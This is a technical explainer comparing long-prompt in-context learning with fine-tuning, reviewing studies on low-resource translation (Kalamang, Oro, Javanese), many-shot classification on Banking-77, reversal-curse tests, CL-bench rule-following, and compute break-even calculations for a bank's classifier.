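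Google used MTOB, a translation benchmark, to advertise its first million-token window. In February 2024, *Our next-generation model*, by Pichai and Hassabis, reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro had matched a human learner. It mentioned the grammar manual but not the sentence pairs, which made it sound as if a manual had replaced training data.

The evidence was weaker than it sounded. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, note that MTOB tests each direction on only 50 short, easy sentences. The person whose translations were compared with the model's could learn from the test sentences during the test, and also graded both sets of translations despite not being fluent in Kalamang. Nobody had separated the effect of the book's explanations from that of the translated example sentences printed among them.

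Aycock and colleagues did so with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one Google had advertised. They measured quality with chrF++, which compares a translation with a human one by breaking both into short pieces, namely runs of one to six characters and of one or two words. If $P$ is the share of the model's pieces that also occur in the human translation, and $R$ is the share of the human translation's pieces that the model produced, then

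$$\text{chrF++} = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

The formula gives $R$ more weight, so omitting text lowers the score more than adding extra text does. With $P$ at 40% and $R$ at 30% the score is 31.6, and with the two swapped it is 37.5. A partly correct word still gets some credit, which is useful for languages that build long words from many parts. But a text can also get credit just for looking like the language, and a score of 35 in one language doesn't mean the same quality as 35 in another.

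| In the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Kalamang material | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Only the example sentences and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five similar example sentences for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

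The book's examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. For translating into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples, but 800 words of well-chosen sentences beat both. Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict a prompt's score from the share of the test's vocabulary it contained. This suggests that the book's explanations help mainly because they happen to include Kalamang words.

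The explanations may still add a little. When both prompts also had the word list and 400 more sentence pairs, the one with the whole book still scored three points higher on translation into Kalamang, but the test had only 100 sentences, so this isn't strong evidence either way. The whole book made translation worse into Guarani, a language Gemini could already translate to some extent. Gemini scored 26.6 with no help, 25.8 with the book's examples and 22.2 with the full book.

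### Can models use grammar at all?

Two studies from June 2026 suggest that the difficulty lies in applying the rules. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts for translating Xibe, spoken in north-west China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. One prompt listed the relevant grammar rules. The other arranged the same rules as a step-by-step analysis of the sentence, which joined words into phrases and phrases into a sentence, and left blanks for the model to fill with meanings. The analysis improved most models' translations. On Chintang, it raised one small Qwen model's rating, given by another language model, by 23 points out of 100. Gains on Xibe were smaller.

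However, the analyses came from collections in which every sentence, including the test sentences, already had its grammatical structure marked. A translator with a new Chintang sentence wouldn't have those markings. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write the analyses themselves, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong. So grammar can replace some translated examples, but it requires another kind of expert annotation.

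Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, instead trained a model to make better use of its prompt. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 11 other languages, with prompts containing dictionary entries, a few sentence pairs and, where available, grammar passages. The reward was the translation's chrF score, which is chrF++ without the word sequences. The model's score from English into Kalamang, which it had never trained on, rose from 25.6 to 34.6. Across five unfamiliar languages, the average rose from 18.3 to 26.8, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 9.2. This matches the result for tables of numbers, where a small Qwen model also learned from other tasks how to use the examples in its prompt.

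Šnajdr and colleagues then repeated the training and testing with one kind of material missing. These are the points lost on Kalamang:

| Removed | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Sentence pairs | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Grammar passages | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The software picked only two grammar passages per sentence, based on overlap in wording, so it may often have picked the wrong ones. Even so, the ranking is consistent with Aycock and colleagues' finding about the book.

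### From five sentence pairs to a thousand

If most of the improvement comes from translated sentences, the next step is to test how much adding more of them helps. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) did this for ten languages in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*. The languages included Ladin, Tamazight, Sudanese Arabic and three from Nigeria (Oro, Efik and Ibibio). They drew examples from a pool of 1,012 translated sentences and tested on 997 others from the same benchmark, FLORES+. The four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, all from 2025 or earlier.

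Gemini did best when translating from English. These are its average chrF++ scores over the ten languages:

| Sentence pairs in the prompt | Chosen at random | Retrieved with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

Fifty retrieved pairs did as well as 250 random ones. The advantage of retrieval shrank as prompts grew, as it did in classification. Here it had to disappear, because 1,000 pairs are nearly the whole pool, so both methods select almost the same pairs.

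The average conceals very different curves. With random examples, Gemini scored as follows:

| Language | No examples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oro | 13.6 | 17.7 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 42.9 |
| Tamazight | 2.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Ladin | 38.9 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 49.3 | 53.9 |
| Efik | 31.3 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 35.6 |
| Sudanese Arabic | 43.9 | 44.8 | 45.5 | 46.1 | 47.5 |

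Tamazight translation improved sharply after one example mostly because Gemini changed scripts, not because it learned the language. Lu and colleagues looked at the outputs and found that Gemini had been writing Tamazight in Latin letters until the example prompted it to use Tifinagh, the script of the reference translations.

Oro is the best case for long prompts because its score kept rising as the prompt grew. A native speaker rated Gemini's Oro translations of one sentence, about valves releasing oil into a tank. The translation made with ten examples looked like Oro but scored 0 out of 100, while the one made with 250 examples scored 60. This is only one sentence, but it suggests that a low chrF++ score may not mean a translation is partly successful.

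Translation into English improved much less. Gemini's average over the ten languages rose by about 4 points between no examples and 1,000, compared with 13 points for translation from English. Gemini already writes good English, so examples can only help it understand the source text. To write Oro, it also needs Oro's words, spelling and word order.

The examples also have to resemble the text to be translated. The FLORES+ sentences are similar in style to Wikipedia. For six languages, Lu and colleagues replaced the benchmark examples with Bible verses, also retrieved with BM25. This made almost no difference for Efik. For Oro, 1,000 verses scored 25.3, compared with 43.2 for 1,000 benchmark pairs. For Quechua, 1,000 verses scored 32.5, slightly worse than no examples at all.

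Dictionaries did little in this study. Lu and colleagues tested two models on Efik and Anaang, adding a dictionary to prompts that already had 25 retrieved sentence pairs. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.55 points to a loss of 0.41, and adding 25 more sentence pairs instead worked better every time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Kalamang results, because Šnajdr and colleagues' prompts held at most five sentence pairs, so the dictionary supplied words the model couldn't get anywhere else. The Efik and Anaang dictionaries were also small and incomplete.

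### Fine-tuning on the same pairs

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B with LoRA to translate from English into Efik. They used either the whole pool or 250 pairs from it, then tested each version with retrieved examples in the prompt:

| Model | No examples | 5 | 25 | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 19.8 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| LoRA on 250 pairs | 24.1 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 28.9 | 29.4 |
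| LoRA on 1,012 pairs | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 30.1 |

The untuned model with 25 examples beat the model trained on all 1,012 by about a point, but those 25 were retrieved from the same 1,012. With random examples, the untuned model scored 26.8 with 100 and 28.1 with 250, so it needed well over 100 to overtake the LoRA-trained model.

Combining training and prompting gave Gemma its best Efik score, 30.1, although the model had already trained on the examples in the prompt. The gain over prompting alone was less than a point. Results for Ibibio were similar. The choice of model mattered more than the method, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31.3 on Efik with no examples.

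A model built for translation is a stronger baseline. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the Kalamang book's roughly 1,200 sentence pairs, which they say takes about an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26.6 with the same pairs in its prompt. Into English, Gemini scored higher, 33.1 to 28.6. Retrieval again made the difference. With a few similar sentences for each word in its prompt, Gemini scored 38.9 into Kalamang, beating NLLB in that direction too.

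### Up to a million tokens

*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* extends the curve much further, with weaker models. Its authors translated Javanese and Sundanese to and from English and Indonesian, using versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B that accept a million tokens. They filled the prompt with between 128 tokens and about a million, and compared different kinds of text:

- ordinary web pages in Javanese or Sundanese, with no translations
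- instructions and answers in the same languages, which Google Translate had produced from English
- sentence pairs, made by having GPT-5 translate Javanese and Sundanese sentences into English or Indonesian

The table gives the best chrF++ score for Javanese at any prompt length. Choosing the best of many lengths slightly inflates the scores, but it does so in every row.

| Text in the prompt | Nemotron, into Javanese | Nemotron, into English | Qwen, into Javanese | Qwen, into English |
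|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 48.8 | 29.8 | 40.0 |
| Web pages | 37.5 | 50.4 | 30.0 | 42.6 |
| Instructions and answers | 38.9 | 51.7 | 30.2 | 43.3 |
| Pairs with English | 39.9 | 51.7 | 32.5 | 43.9 |
| Pairs with Indonesian | 39.5 | 52.1 | 32.4 | 44.1 |

Instructions and answers did almost as well as sentence pairs in three of the four columns, although they contain no translations. This may be partly because half of every sentence pair is in the other language, so a prompt of the same length without translations contains about twice as much Javanese. In the fourth column, Qwen writing Javanese, only pairs helped noticeably. These results are some of the best evidence that unlabelled text can stand in for labelled examples. But the instructions existed only because Google Translate already handles Javanese, so the method may not help the languages that need it most.

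On average, scores rose by about 4 points, levelled off at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, and fell once the examples took up between half and all of the window. Near the limit, Qwen also began to write much longer outputs, a sign that it was no longer processing the prompt properly. The plateau varied by model. Nemotron's best scores all came at 65,000 tokens or fewer, but 13 of Qwen's 16 best scores came at 131,000 or 262,000.

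### Do the two studies conflict?

Scores rise up to 1,000 pairs in one study but level off early in the other, and comparing the two requires converting pairs to tokens. A sample prompt in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* fits eight English–Javanese pairs into 1,024 tokens, an average of at most 128 tokens per pair. Lu and colleagues' results suggest a similar figure, since some of their 1,000-pair prompts just fitted the windows of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, which hold about 128,000 tokens, and others were too long. So 1,000 pairs take up roughly 130,000 tokens, perhaps fewer for Gemini, which splits text differently.

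| Tokens of examples | Sentence pairs | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten languages | Qwen and Nemotron, Javanese and Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,000 | Up to 130 | Rises about 1 point per doubling | Rises |
| 16,000 to 65,000 | 130 to 500 | Rises about 1 point per doubling | Levels off |
| 65,000 to 130,000 | 500 to 1,000 | Rises 0.6 points | Mostly flat |
| 500,000 to a million | 4,000 to 8,000 | Not tested | Falls |

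The studies mostly agree where they overlap. Lu and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly equal for each doubling, but Gemini's last doubling added less than the earlier ones. The sharp falls occurred at lengths that Gemini was not tested at.

Llama 3.3's scores also dropped when its context window was full. As the number of random pairs rose from 500 to 1,000, its score fell from 27.2 to 24.8 on Ibibio and from 28.8 to 25.6 on Oro. Gemini kept improving on both languages with the same examples, which took up only about an eighth of its window. How full the window is may therefore matter more than the number of tokens, although the models differ in other ways.

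Two other differences probably explain why results for Javanese and Sundanese levelled off sooner. Both models already had some ability in these languages, and Gemini's gains were similarly small in the languages it was already strongest in, at 3.7 points for Sudanese Arabic and 5.4 for Mauritian Creole. The sentence pairs, like the Bible verses, also came from a different source than the test sentences, and some were poor. In one pair from the sample prompt, the Javanese text includes an instruction to write a more complex sentence, which is missing from the English.

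Neither study gave a strong model several thousand good pairs in a language like Oro, so nobody knows how far that curve would continue. Few such languages have enough translations to find out. Aycock and colleagues count about 3,300 translated sentences for Kalamang, which they consider at least as many as thousands of other languages have. At 128 tokens each, those sentences would fill less than half a million-token window.

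## Does a model learn from a long prompt or only look things up in it?

On classification tasks, models mostly look things up in the prompt. Nearly all the benefit comes from the examples most similar to the question. Models can also combine statements in a prompt and apply rules they haven't seen before, but less reliably. They are weakest at working out a rule from examples when the prompt doesn't state it.

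The difference matters to the bank because, if the model only finds similar examples in the prompt, a search program could find them instead, and a short prompt containing them would work as well as one holding the whole training set. The Kalamang results already suggested this, since 800 words of well-chosen sentences worked better than an entire grammar book for translating into the language.

### Cutting the links between demonstrations

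A language model reads its prompt through attention, a step in every layer in which each token takes in information from earlier tokens. In a many-shot prompt, attention lets each demonstration draw on earlier ones, so the model could compare them and work out what separates "failed top-up" from "reverted top-up". It also lets the new question draw on the demonstrations. If the model mainly looks up similar examples, only the new question needs to draw on distant tokens.

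Bertsch and colleagues tested this by dividing the demonstrations into blocks and letting each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt, which they found the model needed as an anchor. The new question could still attend to everything. On Banking-77, using the Llama-2 version with a 32,000-token window, blocks of 50 demonstrations gave 95% of the accuracy of unrestricted attention. Other datasets needed blocks of a similar size.

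Accuracy fell to near zero with fewer than ten demonstrations per block, so some comparison between demonstrations was necessary. Above that size, adding more blocks raised accuracy sharply, even though no demonstration could draw on more neighbours than before. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that a longer prompt helps mainly because it contains more relevant examples for the model to find, rather than because the model draws a better boundary between the categories.

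Even with this restriction, when blocks contain 50 demonstrations, a demonstration can attend to as many as 199 others, about a quarter of the 838 that fill this model's window. It can also receive information indirectly from demonstrations further back, because the blocks it attends to have already taken in information from earlier blocks at lower layers. So the experiment shows that direct comparisons between distant demonstrations add little, but not that the model processes each demonstration in isolation.

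The label-sorting result described earlier also counts against pure look-up. If the model only searched for similar examples, their order wouldn't matter, yet sorting them by label lowered performance by 25.7 points on Clinic-150. Each label had about eight examples, so sorting put most examples next to others with the same label. Bertsch and colleagues infer that the model needs examples with different labels close together. Sorting also puts a run of identical labels just before the new question, which may bias the model towards that label. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

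### Which tasks depend on similar examples?

Intent classification may be unusually easy to do by look-up. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, measured how much other tasks depend on similar examples. For each task they made two versions of the prompt. One left out the 10% of examples most similar to the question, as scored by BM25, and the other left out the 10% least similar. They tested both versions at seven prompt lengths $l$ from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and averaged the ratio of the scores:

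$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l} \frac{P_{\text{without least similar}}(l)}{P_{\text{without most similar}}(l)}$$

If a model scores 80 without the least similar examples and 64 without the most similar ones, the ratio is 1.25, and the similar examples clearly matter. A ratio near 1 means they matter no more than the others.

Classification tasks had high ratios. Removing the most similar examples might have removed the correct label from the prompt, so Zou and colleagues also replaced them with dissimilar examples that had the same labels, and found the same pattern.

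They used the ratios to build a benchmark, ManyICLBench, with two groups of tasks. The five "similar-sample" tasks include Banking-77, Clinic-150 and TREC-fine. The 11 "all-sample" tasks include mathematics, news summaries, science questions and several puzzles. These are the average scores of three of the 12 models tested, all from 2024:

| Prompt length, in tokens | Qwen2 72B, similar-sample | Qwen2 72B, all-sample | Llama 3.1 70B, similar-sample | Llama 3.1 70B, all-sample | Mistral Nemo, similar-sample | Mistral Nemo, all-sample |
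|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.4 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 53.3 | 33.4 | 38.3 |
| 8,000 | 65.3 | 50.7 | 66.1 | 55.9 | 58.0 | 39.0 |
| 16,000 | 73.4 | 51.0 | 73.1 | 56.4 | 65.4 | 33.1 |
| 64,000 | 77.5 | 48.0 | 78.5 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 30.5 |
| 128,000 | 77.5 | 48.2 | 65.6 | 18.6 | 61.7 | 27.1 |

On the similar-sample tasks, the two larger models kept improving up to 64,000 tokens. On the all-sample tasks, Mistral Nemo and several other models were already doing worse at 16,000. Llama 3.1's scores stayed steady until the prompt filled its 128,000-token window, then fell sharply. At that length, it got stuck in loops on mathematics problems. In one case it said there were 42 ways to choose two things from nine, though it had correctly answered 36 with shorter prompts.

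A ratio near 1 doesn't establish that a model learns from every example in an "all-sample" task, because the ratio could also be near 1 if the model learned from none of them. The scores suggest that models often learn little from these examples. Going from 1,000 tokens of examples to 16,000 added 37 points to Qwen2's similar-sample score but only 3 to its all-sample score. Zou and colleagues also compared new examples with repeated copies of old ones and found that the new ones helped little on some all-sample tasks. So the benchmark shows which tasks reward look-up, but provides much less evidence that models learn from all the examples in the other tasks.

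For the bank, the most useful test compared the full prompt with one containing only the 10% of examples closest to each question. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 scored almost the same with either prompt, and the difference disappeared by 64,000 tokens. Keeping only the other 90% lowered scores considerably at every length. A search program that picked out the closest examples could therefore have made most of the prompt unnecessary, although 10% of a 64,000-token Banking-77 prompt is still roughly 270 examples.

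### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

When the prompt contains facts instead of labelled examples, looking them up has an advantage over training on them. Models have trouble using a fact they learned in training when a question reverses the relationship it describes, a problem researchers call the reversal curse. A model fine-tuned on a sentence of the form "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?", but it can easily do so when the sentence is in the prompt.

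*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on several such tests, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one dataset about invented celebrities, a training sentence might name Daphne Barrington and then say she directed "A Journey Through Time". The test gives the description and asks the model to pick the name from four options.

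Gemini got nearly every question right with the whole dataset in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose a different celebrity, one whose name had come after the description in training. Fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each token from the ones before it, so a sentence that starts with the name doesn't train it to get from the description to the name. A prompted model can find the description in the text and read off the name beside it.

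A reversal needs only one sentence, but Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the model could combine two, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", to infer that all troff are yomp. They used nonsense words so that the model couldn't already know the answer. Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because some of these inferences follow simple word patterns. Prompting did much better than fine-tuning, so the prompted model did more than find and copy a sentence.

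The gap was smaller in a more realistic test, which used 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects, again with nonsense words. Prompting was still ahead overall, but the fine-tuned model could now answer some reversed questions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped it. For example, learning that eagles have wings may help a model connect them with birds even if it has only read that "birds include eagles". Both methods did badly when the articles stated only one fact about a category.

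The researchers put only about an eighth of the 2,200 articles in the prompt, because some facts appeared more than once and the model performed worse as the prompt grew. Nonsense words may also have made prompting less effective, since Gemini did worse on the celebrity questions when the names were nonsense.

Fine-tuning could match prompting without any new facts. Lampinen and colleagues put the training set in a prompt, had a model write out what followed from it, and added those sentences to the training data. Fine-tuning worked much better on this larger set, and the resulting model did about as well as the prompted one, often better. A bank that fine-tunes a model on "the Gold account has no foreign fees" should therefore also include "the account with no foreign fees is Gold".

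### Learning an invented grammar

In those tests, the text stated every fact. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* required models to infer the grammar of an invented language. The researchers wrote rules that build strings of symbols step by step. For example, one rule replaces a placeholder with either "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability. The models saw only the finished strings.

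To test them, the researchers paired new valid strings with strings that a single edit had made ungrammatical. A model that has learned the grammar should give the valid strings a higher probability. The score is the chance that it does so for a randomly chosen valid string and a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

The study covered 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, all of them scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the most that all the models could fit, average scores for the model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. With the same number of strings, fine-tuning usually scored higher than prompting, and its lead grew as strings were added. Prompting came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

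Changing the symbols while keeping the grammar had a large effect on prompting and a much smaller one on fine-tuning. Prompting did worst with tokens that barely appeared in the model's pretraining data. If the model had learned the abstract grammar, its performance wouldn't depend so much on which symbols were used.

Neither method gave the models a flexible understanding of the rules. The researchers changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the resulting languages without further examples. Both methods did well only on the language closest to the original and did about equally badly on the rest.

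This result need not contradict Lampinen and colleagues, because the two studies test different abilities. Prompting did better when the model had to combine facts stated in the text, and fine-tuning did better when it had to extract a pattern from many samples. The earlier results on Parity-20 and on tables of numbers fit the second case. The grammar study tried few training settings and used only base models, so it doesn't show how well a model that reasons at length could work out the rules from a prompt.

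### When must one method win?

Chlon and Huang take a more general approach and ask what can be proved for any model. They measure the benefit of a set of examples in bits, as the reduction in the code length of the correct answer. A model that raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to 50% saves one bit. Their main theorem says that, on average, the saving is

$$\text{saving} = \text{information stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

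and that this holds for prompts and fine-tuned weights alike. The first term is what the stored examples reveal about the answer. Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations, such as which labels exist. Even examples with random labels can provide it, so part of what demonstrations contribute is neither look-up nor learning the task. Decoding loss is the amount by which the model's prediction falls short of the best one possible from what it has stored.

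From this Chlon and Huang derive conditions under which one method must win:

- Fine-tuning must win if it saves more bits than anyone could get from the examples that fit in the window. This can happen only when there are more examples than fit.
- Prompting must win if it saves more bits than the trainable weights could store, again allowing for prior repair. This can happen only when the fine-tuning method trains very few numbers or stores them very coarsely.

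The theorem does not settle any other case. Its proofs assume that the examples and the new question come independently from the same task, and that the stored examples leak no information about the question. Applying the conditions also requires knowing exactly how much the examples reveal about the answer, which is possible for artificial data but not for a bank's data.

In the researchers' main test, on artificial regression problems, a tiny transformer could read either the last 8 or the last 16 examples. Fine-tuning did better than the 8-example prompt once there were 128 examples to train on, and better than the 16-example prompt once there were 256. The conditions gave an answer in 25 of 64 comparisons, and all 25 answers were correct. When all the examples fitted in the window, every fine-tuning schedule the researchers tried made the model worse.

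Neither condition could settle the bank's choice. The first doesn't hold because all of Banking-77 fits in GPT-6 Astra's window. The second doesn't hold because identifying one of 77 labels takes at most 6.3 bits, so prompting can't save more than 6.3 bits on one label, while a single pair of LoRA matrices with 65,536 numbers can hold about a million bits at 16 bits per number.

The bank would have to compare the methods on held-out questions, and the paper provides a procedure for this. After each question, the procedure compares the probabilities the two methods gave the right answer and updates a running score. The bank can stop once the score passes a set threshold, with at most a 5% risk of picking the wrong method. In simulated tests with GPT-2, the procedure picked the better method in 61,948 of 64,000 runs and the worse one in 4. It requires access to the models' probabilities, which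 not every company's interface provides.

### Following rules the model has never met

A bank's manual may contain rules that exist nowhere else. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether models can use such material. It contains 500 texts written by experts, including the laws of a fictional country and the manual for an invented drone system. Each text comes with several tasks, for a total of 1,899. The inputs average 10,400 tokens, so they fit easily in any current window. When a model was tested without the texts, it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

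Ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% on average. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | All tasks | Applying specialist knowledge | Applying a system of rules | Following a procedure | Finding patterns in data or simulating a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
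| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% |

The scoring makes these numbers look worse than they are. Each task has a checklist averaging 16.6 items, and an answer has to satisfy every one. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks, if its errors were independent:

$$0.92^{16.6} \approx 0.25$$

In one failed drone task, the user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the command wasn't in the manual and refused to use it, but failed to apply the rest of the manual. Its alternative plan left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and never filled in the drone's number or the destination.

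The legal tasks show a similar contrast. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved finding and applying explicit provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. The models did much worse on tasks that involved weighing evidence and giving advice, even though the text supplied the law in both cases.

CL-bench is mostly a test of following stated rules. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 requirements for the benchmark's tasks and found that the task or text states 72% of them outright, while only 2% have to be inferred from an example. The paper also tried twelve methods of helping models use the text. They did little better than putting the whole text in the prompt, so hidden information was not the models' main problem. Dou and colleagues found that, for each model, more than half of the failed answers ignored something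 in the text and at least 60% misapplied something.

Few newer scores are available. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* lists only MiniMax M3, which scored 20.5%, lower than GPT-5.1. Dou and colleagues tested models several releases older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do considerably better.

### Does training on long contexts weaken what a model knows?

Developers train models on longer texts so that the models make better use of long prompts. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, argue that this has a drawback. If the text in front of a model already contains the information it needs to predict the next token, training puts less pressure on the model to store that information in its weights.

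The researchers trained small models, with 20 to 750 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, cut into pieces of between 512 and 32,768 tokens. They then tested the models on short questions with no supporting text. Scores on language understanding and general knowledge rose as the pieces grew to about 2,048 tokens, then fell as they grew longer. The models predicted ordinary text best when trained on pieces of about 8,192 tokens. When the researchers kept the pieces long but removed the long-range connections within them, the rise and fall disappeared, so length alone was not the cause.

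A second experiment, by Uzunoglu and colleagues, varied how useful the context was during training. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the right field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test also supplied documents supporting the correct answer. They did worse when it supplied no documents or documents supporting a wrong answer. The researchers call this "context addiction".

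They also prove that a longer context never increases the minimum amount of task information a model must store to reach a given error rate, because the model can always ignore the extra text. This shows that a model could store less, but not that training will make it do so.

The pretraining results may not carry over to large models. All the models in that experiment trained on the same number of tokens, while a developer can add long texts to its usual training data. The test questions were also short, which favours models trained on short pieces, and Uzunoglu and colleagues found evidence that this partly explains where the peaks fall. But in two released families they cite, Microsoft's Phi-3 and the open-source OLMo 3, the long-context versions scored below the short-context ones on tests with few or no examples, despite training on more data.

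The fine-tuning result is more relevant to a bank. If the bank always includes the right page of the manual in the prompt during training, the model may come to depend on that page and rely on whatever text replaces it. Including some training questions with no page, or with an irrelevant one, might prevent this. A similar mixture helped in the translation and database experiments described earlier.

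## When is it cheaper to fine-tune than to keep paying for a long prompt?

Fine-tuning has a one-off cost, while a long prompt adds to the cost of every query, so fine-tuning becomes cheaper after enough queries. If the model reads the examples afresh each time, fine-tuning breaks even after fewer than 100 queries. If it reuses a stored copy of the prompt, the break-even point is tens of thousands of queries, based on computing work alone. At late 2026 retail prices, the break-even point ranges from a few hundred queries to about 50,000, depending mostly on what the provider charges for stored tokens.

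### When the model reads the examples afresh

A model does about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, because it multiplies the weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses this rule to estimate how much computation a model's answers take. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two are for making a prediction, as in ordinary use. The other four are for working backwards from the error, two to find how each layer's input contributed to it and two to find how each weight did.

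Let $N$ be the number of weights, $D$ the number of tokens of examples and $E$ the number of passes over them in training. Reading the examples once takes $2ND$ operations, and training takes $6NDE$. The new question costs the same under both methods, so it drops out. The two methods have cost the same after $Q$ queries when

$$Q \times 2ND = 6NDE, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = 3E$$

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned with 30 passes over the examples, so fine-tuning would break even after 90 queries. With the five passes that Casanueva and colleagues used to train BERT on the full set of bank questions, it would break even after 15. The size of the model and the number of examples don't change the break-even point, because they raise the costs of fine-tuning and of the long prompt in the same proportion.

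These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and 90,000 tokens of examples, the longest prompt that Xiao and colleagues tested:

$$\text{reading once} = 2 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 90{,}000 = 1.44\times10^{15}$$

$$\text{training} = 6 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 90{,}000 \times 30 = 1.30\times10^{17}$$

This calculation leaves out attention. Attention adds little to fine-tuning, because each training example is a short text processed on its own. In a 90,000-token prompt it adds about $2.1\times10^{15}$ operations, more than the weights do, which lowers the break-even point to 36 queries. LoRA lowers it further, to about 24, because training skips computing gradients for the fixed weights and so takes closer to four operations per weight than six.

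### When the provider stores the prompt

A KV cache avoids the waste of processing the same examples again for every query. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. It compares each later token with the keys to work out how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds up the values in those proportions. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so if every prompt begins with the same 3,000 examples, the server can compute their keys and values once and reuse them. Providers sell this as prompt caching.

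The stored text has to match the new prompt from the first token on, because changing one example near the beginning changes the keys and values of everything after it. The bank should therefore put its examples first and the customer's question last. Retrieved demonstrations normally can't use the cache because they change with each question.

With the examples in the cache, the model applies its weights only to the new tokens, about 30 for a bank question and its label. A fine-tuned model does the same work on those tokens. What remains is the attention from each new token to the 90,000 stored ones. For every stored token in every layer, the model multiplies and adds across the full width of the layer twice, once for the key and once for the value. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with a width of 4,096, so the extra work per query is

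$$4 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 90{,}000 \times 30 = 1.42\times10^{12}$$

That is about a thousandth of the work of applying the weights to the whole prompt again. Dividing the training cost by it gives the new break-even point:

$$\frac{1.30\times10^{17}}{1.42\times10^{12}} \approx 92{,}000 \text{ queries}$$

Subtracting the one reading needed to fill the cache brings this down to about 89,000 questions. A bank with 1,000 questions a day would reach that number in three months.

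Writing the division with letters shows what the result depends on. With $L$ layers of width $d$ and $q$ new tokens per query,

$$Q \approx \frac{6NDE}{4LdDq} = \frac{3NE}{2Ldq}$$

The number of examples cancels out again, but the break-even point still depends on the number of new tokens, because each token the model writes has to attend to the whole stored prompt. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it names a category, the break-even point drops from about 90,000 queries to about 2,700.

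### Measured times

Xiao and colleagues timed the methods on real hardware, one query at a time. With 90,000 tokens of examples, fine-tuning took over 40 minutes to set up, more than 1,500 times as long as their retrieval baseline, while the stored prompt took 13 seconds. Once running, the fine-tuned model answered 8.9 questions a second, using 4.6% of the baseline's time per query. The model with the stored prompt answered 6.8 a second, using 6%.

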